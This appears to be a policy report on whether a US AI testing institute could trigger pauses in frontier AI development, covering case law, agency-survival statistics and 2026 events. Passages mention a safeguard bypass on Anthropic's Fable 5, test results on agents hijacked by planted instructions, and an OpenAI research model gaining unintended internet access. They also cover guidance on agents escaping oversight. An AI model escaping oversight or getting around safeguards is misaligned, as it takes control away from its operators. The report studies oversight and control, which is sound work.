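An agency head can also keep the money and staff but use them for something else. In the late 1970s the Indian Health Service began a programme that treated disabled Native American children in the Southwest. In 1985 it ended the treatment and reassigned the staff to a nationwide consulting effort. Families sued, and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review the decision, because Congress had given the service a lump sum without requiring that any of it be spent on that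 programme.

If Congress gave the institute a lump sum for evaluating AI, a director could move every tester from American frontier models to Chinese ones. Congress could prevent this by setting aside money for a named task, but it would have to foresee which task somebody might want to abandon.

Relocation can drive out staff without dismissing anyone. When the Interior Department moved most of the Bureau of Land Management's headquarters jobs out of Washington during Trump's first term, 287 of the 328 affected employees retired or found other work. The next administration moved the headquarters back, but it could not order the employees who had left to return.

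### Removal protection from Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For most of a century, Congress had a standard way to prevent what happened to the science board. It let presidents dismiss members of certain commissions only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. Franklin Roosevelt ignored such a limit in 1933 when he dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

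In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that presidents could dismiss executive officers at will. But in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it upheld the FTC clause because it considered the commission's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of other bodies.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how the Court then narrowed the precedent, especially from 2010 onward. In 2025 Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, and members of at least eight agencies sued. One was Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump dismissed because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

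On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. Roberts held that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, issues in-house orders against companies and sues on the government's behalf.

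An order to stop training would almost certainly count too. If Congress created a commission with the power to issue such orders, the president could dismiss its members at will, even if the law said otherwise. Congress also could not assume that the commission would lose its powers along with its independence. In earlier cases the Court struck down the removal clause and left the rest of the law in force, and Roberts pointed to that practice in a footnote.

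One question the ruling left open could help a weaker trigger body. Roberts noted that not all offices created by Congress have executive power, and cited an earlier case that distinguished lawsuits from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect the members of a body that only tests models and publishes the results. But if another law required companies to stop when a result passed a limit, the body would in effect be deciding what private companies may do, and the president would have a much stronger claim to control it.

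The Federal Reserve is another possible exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Neither reading would help an AI commission much, because the tradition goes back to the country's first national banks.

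The Court also did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss lesser officers whom a department head appoints. If the institute stays inside NIST, its director could be such an officer. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought the majority's language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If later courts agree, career staff at NIST will have less reason to look beyond the current president, and the institute's reputation will do less to protect its findings.

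Peter Shane, a legal scholar, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) that the Court ignored the practical consequences of its decision. He cites a concurrence by Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority but pointed out that the agencies keep all the powers Congress gave them and that the president can now in effect exercise those powers. Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take them back. A strong pause commission would therefore give every future president a way to halt a company's work, which is the kind of misuse developers fear from a trigger body.

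The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still limit presidential control through procedure. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. These rules would make it harder for a president to call a pause for political reasons. But under them a president could also block a pause by leaving seats empty, unless the law made a pause the default and required a vote to continue training.

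### How often the law helped

Supporters of a statute can reply that a president who attacks a statutory body has to break or evade a law. Courts can then enforce the body's duties, the public can see what has happened, and opponents gain time. The table shows how far each benefit appeared in the three main cases.

| Body | Duties that courts enforced | Public record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Board | None, and apparently no member sued | Protests, but no new members by September | None |
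| USAID | Payment for finished work | Formal notice to Congress, which then cancelled some of the money itself | About five months from the first order to closure |
| Office of Technology Assessment | None | Open debate over the budget | Until the fiscal year ended |

The law did not restore the body in any of these cases, and courts enforced a duty in only one. But all three are famous defeats, so they are poor evidence of how often statutes fail. When Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, a court stopped him. The law firm Paul, Weiss recounts that a district judge blocked Cook's removal and an appeals panel let the order stand, so she stayed in her post while her case continued.

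NSF also shows that Congress can protect most of an agency's budget without protecting its staff or grants. Widder reports that appropriators rejected a proposed 57% cut in January 2026 and gave the foundation $8.75 billion. Even so, the administration has reduced the foundation's staff by 30% and frozen or ended research grants, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Baldwin Call on Chair Cassidy to Hold Hearing for NSF Director* (2026).

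For fiscal year 2027, the White House proposed a 43% cut to NSF's technology directorate, which Congress had created by law. It also proposed closing NSF's social science directorate, which has no statutory charter. These are only two offices, and Congress may reject the budget request, but the proposals fit the view that a statute protects an office's existence better than its capacity to work.

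Delay helps a trigger body less than it helps most agencies. Slaughter won her first court order about four months after her dismissal. A 90-day pause that began when she was dismissed would have ended by then, and a developer that had stopped would not have known during the pause who was entitled to make the next finding.

### Triggers that need no official decision

If officials' judgement is the weak point, one remedy is a rule that takes effect without it. Congress could prohibit training above a stated limit until the developer's model passes certain safety tests, without requiring a commission's decision. Kydland and Prescott's argument for simple rules supports this approach, and Pachocki's common limits could work the same way.

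Congress has tried automatic triggers before, with mixed results. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set falling targets for the federal deficit and required across-the-board spending cuts if the projected deficit was too high. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, had to calculate the cuts, and the president had to order them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement because it considered calculating the cuts to be executive work, which could not be given to an official whom Congress could dismiss. In 1987, Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and relaxed the targets. In 1990, facing very large cuts, it replaced the targets.

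A later budget trigger, agreed in 2011, did take effect. Congress intended its automatic cuts to be so unpleasant that lawmakers would negotiate an alternative. They didn't, and the cuts began in March 2013 after a two-month postponement. Congress later softened them several times. With an automatic trigger, a cut or a pause happens if Congress does nothing, but Congress can still change the rule once the drawbacks become clear.

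The 1984 hazardous waste law is a more encouraging precedent. Congress set dates after which companies could not dispose of untreated hazardous waste on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards, so the industry had a reason to want the agency to act. The agency completed the last major set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline. A pause law written this way would remove a president's incentive to leave the institute without a director, because the institute could not then clear anyone to continue.

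Somebody still has to take the measurement, and *Bowsher* suggests that this person would exercise executive power if the result had legal force. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire a government official who had that job. Congress could instead let developers measure their own models and allow rivals to sue them for false reports. That would reduce the government's role, but enforcement would depend on what rivals can discover.

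Automatic rules are also easy to game. Suppose a model is over the limit but has a 20% chance of passing any one test because the results vary. If its developer can run the test five times and use the best result, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The rule would have to fix the number of attempts in advance. It would also have to use a measure that tracks danger well. Kaplan's objection to perplexity is more serious here because no official could correct the rule when training methods change.

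### Contracts among developers

Developers could also bind themselves to one another. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the others pause related work until they have adequate safeguards. In one version the developers make a formal agreement, and in another they share an auditor. If one of them kept training, the others could ask a court to stop it or award compensation.

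Compensation could make joining more attractive. In the earlier example, a payment of 6 from a rival that broke the agreement would cut the developer's loss from 9 to 3 and the threshold for joining from 75% to 50%. But losses from falling behind in AI are hard to prove, so the contract would need to set the amount in advance. American courts generally refuse to enforce such an amount if it looks like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the harm.

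The larger obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products is an obvious target. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the act does not let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers could argue that they were agreeing on a safety standard and would still compete in every other way, but the risk would be considerable. Anyone harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage, and courts will not enforce an agreement whose purpose is illegal.

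The Justice Department can say in a letter, in advance, that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter would not stop private lawsuits, and the department could change its mind. The Defense Production Act has offered stronger protection. It gave companies a defence against antitrust claims if they acted under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement that the attorney general had approved. Officials used it in 2020 for an agreement among makers and distributors of medical supplies. A pause contract approved this way would depend on the president's appointees, much as an institute without a statute does.

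Congress could instead pass an antitrust exemption for pause agreements that meet stated conditions. The exemption would not bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, including foreign rivals, and courts would still have to interpret its conditions. But it would need no annual budget, staff or director, so a president would have far fewer ways to undermine it than to undermine a statutory institute.

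## Whether the institute kept its independence and influence, July 2025 to December 2026

After the June 2025 renaming, the institute had no executive order behind it, and its mission came from a commerce secretary's press statement. Over the next eighteen months it took on more work and signed agreements with more developers, but its leadership kept changing and the White House restricted what it could publish. In 2026 the government and OpenAI each halted frontier models. Those halts are the first direct evidence of who can stop a model in practice and how much the institute's findings matter.

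### The AI Action Plan and the tests of Chinese models

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for federal agencies that gave the institute a prominent role. The institute was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers. It was also to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. The plan also gave NIST, "including CAISI", the task of making sure that standards and response frameworks for incidents cover AI, as quoted by two NIST officials in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon 2026). The plan restored some of the presidential backing that the institute had lost when Trump revoked Biden's order, though Trump could withdraw it just as easily.

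The institute published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It found that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. Lutnick presented the results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. The institute published an evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

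A third evaluation was less convenient for him. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), this Chinese model was probably the most capable one with downloadable weights when it came out in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model released only four months earlier. The model would help users develop software exploits, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open models that the institute had tested. If the institute had written only what its superiors wanted to hear, it would probably have reported a wider American lead and left out the model's better resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks.

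The GLM-5.2 assessment is therefore some evidence that the institute reports honestly. But it did not harm any American company, and officials who want to warn the public about Chinese AI could still use it. A finding that an American model had crossed an agreed limit would be a much harder test of the institute's honesty.

### Agreements with three more developers

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They are similar in scope to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that the 2024 agreements were "ongoing" on updated terms.

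The institute had lost its executive order, its name and part of its mission, yet three more large developers promised it access, and the first two accepted new terms rather than leave. This is the best evidence so far that a body without a statute can support limited commitments. But the renegotiation also shows that the government will reopen an agreement when its priorities change. If a developer joined a pause on similar terms, the government might seek to renegotiate the trigger condition after an election.

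Later in May the department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation, Transformer reports. Nothing suggests that anyone cancelled the agreements. But a developer deciding whether to pause needs to know what its rivals have promised, and the department needed no one's permission to make that harder to find out.

### Two directors in three months

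In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, and the government dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started. Axios reported that he had spent four days in the job. In the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) wrote that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked someone else. The outlet corrected an earlier version that described him as leaving the institute. These accounts may describe the same few days, since new employees often start with onboarding.

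The more important disagreement is over who made the decision. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. But MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Transformer also says the White House intervened. If it did, it judged the head of a technical office partly by his former employer. Few people have learned to test frontier models without working for a frontier developer, so a director's job could come to depend on which companies the president likes.

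Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the job instead and resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as the institute's acting director. In November the institute still had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

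The vacancy did not stop the institute from working, because an acting director can still sign a finding. But it does fit Freeman and Jacobs' account of how presidents weaken agencies. Because the institute has no statute, we cannot tell from its recent history whether one would have prevented the vacancy. No law protected the institute, so nobody had to break one to leave the post empty. A law that only created the post of director would not have filled it.

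### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it concerns defending government and private computer systems against attackers who use AI. Section 3, on access to frontier models, affected the institute most.

Trump put three departments in charge of this work: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary "through the Director" of NIST. The order does not name the institute, whereas under Biden's October 2024 memorandum the institute itself was to carry out voluntary testing before release.

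The three departments had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting a shorter list of officials, which leaves out Commerce and NIST. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners.

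Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but not under other laws. Ten days later Lutnick used export-control law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence.

The new threshold does not commit developers to pause. The government will measure a model and declare whether it has crossed the threshold, but the developer makes no promise about what it will do then, and it can decline to take part. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that was hard to control but poor at breaking into computers would stay below it. The Congressional Research Service says that 30 days may be too short to identify a model's risks, and that the order provides no new money for the work.

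Trump did not change the institute's official mission. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute's web page, still describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing. But after June, a developer whose model was good at hacking also had to deal with the NSA, which had far more staff and a direct instruction from the president. Transformer reported in July that the institute would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, so the officials in charge may still rely on its testers, though they decide when to do so.

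### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

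The institute continued to publish some of its work, so ABC News's November report that it had stopped publishing its research is too broad. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the instruction, and published guidance on AI incidents in October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft now open for comment, followed on 24 November. NIST also lists joint work with the British institute among its recent news.

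The evidence fits a narrower restriction, under which the institute can still publish its methods and at least some results on Chinese models, but keeps its results on new American models inside the government or shares them privately with the companies. In late 2024, by contrast, it and its British counterpart published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In June 2026 the administration withdrew the institute's permission to publish the results that matter for a pause, before any developer had promised to stop because of such a result. This damages the case for a body without a statute more than the changes of director do, because even an institute limited to measuring would have to publish its results.

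A law that only established the institute would not have prevented this either. Congress would also have had to require publication by a deadline and decide how to handle classified findings. The instruction is therefore an argument only for a statute with such specific requirements. The administration may have had a legitimate reason for it, since a detailed report on how well a model can break into computers could help attackers. That concern applies less to a statement that only gives whether a model is above or below a limit, which would be enough for a pause.

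### The institute's budget

Published figures for the institute's budget differ mainly because of a loan. ABC News gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriates. Transformer gives about $15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology.

The comparisons with Britain differ for the same reason. ABC News reports that the British institute has about eight times the American institute's budget, while Transformer reports almost six times. Eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million, so the two outlets roughly agree on the British budget. The $20 million and $100 million figures in other reports come from proposed laws, and the institute has not received that money.

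The British institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American one. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American institute with none. The American institute may have reported its findings privately or found problems too sensitive to publish. But a developer comparing the two from outside would see evidence that the British institute's work changes products, and would have to take the American institute's work on trust.

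### How the government took Anthropic's models offline

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

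Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported Anthropic's account that officials had acted after learning of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and would get similar help from models the government had placed no controls on, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

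Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies selling chips to China, but had never sent one this broad. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

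Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if the software stayed where it was. A bill to extend export controls to remote access was also before Congress, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. If a court agreed, the halt would have had no statute behind it, like Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

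Lutnick signed the letter, but he may not have been the main decision-maker. Transformer describes a struggle for influence involving the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models beforehand, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." A few days after the letter, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) listed susceptibility to outside interests among the reasons to distrust the administration's oversight of AI.

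Kessler's account also gives the institute a larger role in the decision than Transformer's does. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that the institute was responsible for assessing models. Transformer's claim that the institute's tests had little influence could still be true, since officials can see test results and decide on other grounds. Kessler was also defending the decision in public and had good reason to make it sound technical.

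After the controls ended, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness was the apparent reason for the halt. But Anthropic benefited from the claim, and the institute had been told not to publish. In a pause that developers had agreed to in advance, a public finding should settle this sort of dispute.

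The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, and both models were available again by 30 June. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Fall held technical meetings with the company, and the institute's tests of the new safeguards may have given officials a reason to lift the controls. But Anthropic said the original letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company could not have known in advance what would satisfy the government.

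Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic or were just extreme hawks on national security. Other developers could not tell either, and they could learn almost nothing from the halt about whether a promised pause would end on time. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

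### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced milder pressure of the same kind two weeks later. On 26 June it previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes the announcement as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. Officials later approved the wider release.

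OpenAI had agreed to a request to wait, which no known law required, but it had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". A voluntary scheme backed by that threat may get more cooperation than one based on goodwill. But developers are responding to what officials might do next, so their cooperation could end when a new administration seems less willing to send such letters.

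The institute was again on the sidelines. Its agreement with OpenAI gave it no part in deciding whether the public could use a model.

### OpenAI's own pause and the guidance that followed

OpenAI has also paused its own work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then changed its frontier training to run without live internet access and added a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

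This was much closer than the June episode to the kind of pause described in proposals for common limits, because OpenAI stopped training in response to a loss of control. It also shows that a developer will accept a short halt while its rivals continue. But OpenAI decided for itself when the problem was serious enough to stop and when it was safe to resume. No account describes the institute taking part in either decision. With its new controls, the company could comply with an outside body's finding in under a minute, but its policy proposals would leave decisions about model releases to developers.

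About two weeks after OpenAI resumed, the institute and two security agencies published voluntary advice on similar incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits or escape human oversight. It advises developers to have ways to shut agents down quickly, to check and strengthen containment before letting them resume, and to notify the government.

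These practices are the closest the institute has come to writing terms for stopping and restarting AI development. They also cover loss of control in American models, which the 2025 mission did not clearly include. In this respect the institute's work has outgrown its mandate, which supports the view that usefulness protects an office better than its legal text does.

The practices would still need much more work to serve as a trigger for a pause. A common method for scoring incident severity is still listed as future work, so two developers could judge the same event differently. The developer also decides whether its containment is good enough to resume. Developers could agree to adopt the practices and name an outside body to make those judgements, but the institute has not offered to be that body.

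### The White House Accord

On 29 September, during OpenAI's pause, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to guard against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

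The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire their auditors, Reuters reported. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and the reported terms contain no condition under which a company must stop training or delay a release.

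The accord also leaves the checking to auditors hired by the companies. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The institute would be a natural choice because it already has testing agreements with four of the six signatories, but no published account describes it as having that role.

### Who controlled each halt

The accord is included in the table for comparison, although it did not halt anything.

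| | Who could start a halt | Who could end it | Did the institute matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June | The Commerce Secretary, with the president's advisers competing to influence him | The Commerce Secretary, or possibly a court | Somewhat: it tested the models and later the safeguards, apparently with little effect on the decision to halt |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Officials, by making a request that OpenAI accepted | Officials in practice, though OpenAI may have been legally free to go ahead | Very little |
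| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI | No known part |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Each company, for its own models | The same company | No known part |

The institute did not start or end any of these halts, partly because nobody had asked it to, so the table is not evidence that it would have failed as a trigger body. The table does show that officials did not treat the institute's opinion as a condition for stopping a model.

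The two government interventions support only part of the case for a statute. To give developers predictability, Congress would need to limit export-control powers as well as establish the institute. Otherwise a president could halt a model with another letter, without using the official trigger.

OpenAI's pause somewhat supports the case for limited commitments, because it lasted eleven days, well within a presidential term, and needed no law. On this evidence, a promise that OpenAI's rivals would also stop for two weeks after a similar incident seems achievable. The companies would still need someone to confirm that the incident had happened, and the institute can currently do so publicly only with the White House's permission.

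### Closer to the White House

Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the institute soon complied, taking its current name by 12 October. Its published tasks are almost word for word those that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so this renaming did not change its mandate.

A change in who directs the staff mattered more. The Information reported that the administration would move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the institute, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. In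 November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The two reports probably describe the same arrangement, though only the first mentions a physical move.

Critics fear that officials could now alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. The institute never had legal independence, since Lutnick could always direct its work, although ABC News calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. It did have some distance from the people who argue over AI policy at the White House. If political appointees handle the findings first, the long-term reputation of NIST's career staff will protect developers less.

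The other reading is that working near the president's advisers may help the institute's officials get a test result read before the next letter goes out. In June, the people deciding how to treat Anthropic largely ignored the institute's tests. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring its leaders closer to decisions on AI. Kratsios already wants the institute to have a bigger budget. However, the institute's officials will have to compete with a coordinating body that Trump also set up in October, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, and with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of coordinating AI policy.

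So far there is little evidence for either reading. By November the institute had no larger appropriation and no permanent director, which counts against the hope that the move would bring it more influence and money. Nobody has identified a finding that the White House changed, and the limits on publication came months before the reported move. But the fear that findings would be softened is hard to dismiss, because those limits would keep outsiders from detecting it.

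The two readings also lead to different conclusions about a pause. Influence in the White House would help the institute persuade officials to act on a dangerous model, and could make the government's own decisions to halt a model better informed. Developers considering a joint pause, however, need a finding that does not depend on whether the president wants it. A statute that placed the institute inside NIST would not necessarily ensure such a finding, because the institute's officials could stay on NIST's payroll and still take informal instructions from the White House.

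## How long executive-created bodies last, in the United States and abroad

By November 2026 the institute was three years old, had no statute and was on its third name. Political scientists have followed several hundred American agencies from creation to closure. Their counts give some idea of whether that record is normal and provide a check on the 12% yearly risk in the earlier calculation.

### How researchers measure survival

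Survival analysis can estimate how long agencies last using both closed agencies and those still open. Averaging the ages of closed agencies alone would leave out the open ones, which are often the longest-lived. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

For each year of age, the researcher counts the agencies that reached that age and calculates what share of them closed during the year. This share is the hazard. An agency that is still open when the data end counts towards every year it has completed and then drops out. If 4 of 100 new agencies close in their first year, the hazard for that year is 4%. If 6 of the remaining 96 close in their second year, the hazard is 6.25%, and 90 agencies are left. With hₙ as the hazard in year n, the chance of lasting n years is

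S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

The earlier example used this formula with every hazard set at 12%. Researchers can also estimate how much a circumstance, such as a change in the president's party, multiplies the hazard.

### How often American agencies close

Herbert Kaufman made the best-known early count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 organisations he found in the executive departments in 1923, only 27 no longer existed by 1973. That is about 15% in fifty years, or roughly 0.3% a year.

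Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies. An office that opened in 1935 and closed in 1950, for example, would appear in neither of Kaufman's lists. Lewis used the government's official manual, which has an appendix of closed agencies, to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. His main model covers 6,477 agency-years, so the average risk of termination was about 3.9% a year, more than ten times Kaufman's figure.

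Lewis counted an agency as ended only if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed together. A new name, or a transfer of the whole agency to another department, was not enough. By that rule the institute has survived, because it has changed its name twice and some of its functions but has stayed inside NIST.

### Legal origin

Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as agencies created by executive action. Kaufman had found no difference. In *Agencies by Presidential Design*, Howell and Lewis (2002) sorted 425 agencies from 1946 to 1995 into finer categories.

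| How the agency was created | Number | Average years lasted | Share with their own budget line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | 180 | 17.6 | 71% |
| Executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 42% |
| Department order | 172 | 12.1 | 49% |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 87% |

The averages do not correct for agencies that were still open when the data ended, so they are useful only for comparing the groups. The institute belongs with the agencies created by department order, because the Commerce Department set it up and Biden's order never mentioned it.

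*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), a later analysis of much the same data, did make the correction. In its main estimates, the yearly risk of termination was about 65% lower for agencies created by statute than for those created by executive order, and about 32% lower for those created by department order. An office created by department order, like the institute, would therefore run about twice the risk of a statutory one. The advantage of department orders over executive orders is less certain. It is smaller and not statistically significant in one of the paper's other models.

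If that advantage is real, location may explain some of it. Howell and Lewis show that presidents placed almost half of the agencies they created by executive order in the Executive Office of the President, while 84% of those created by department order were in cabinet departments. A new president is likely to clear out the Executive Office first. Moving the institute's senior officials to the White House, as the administration reportedly planned in autumn 2026, would make it more like the agencies created by executive order, which were shorter-lived.

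Statutory agencies may last longer partly because Congress writes laws for agencies that already have strong support. Lewis treated institutional design as a cause of survival in his 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*. In a 2004 follow-up article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, he tried to separate the effects of design from those of politics. He accounted for an agency's size, its type of work and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress when it was created. He still found that a statute raised an agency's chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and its chance of lasting fifty years by 20 to 30 points.

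Lewis nevertheless calls statutory creation "not a sufficient guarantor" of durable policy, because a new majority can pass a new law. He found that agencies lasted even longer when Congress also limited the president's control over them, for example by exempting their budgets from White House review or requiring a balance of parties among their leaders. His explanation is that such agencies produce policies closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, and that Congress's views shift more slowly than the presidency changes hands. Boards and commissions without these protections were less durable than agencies with a single head.

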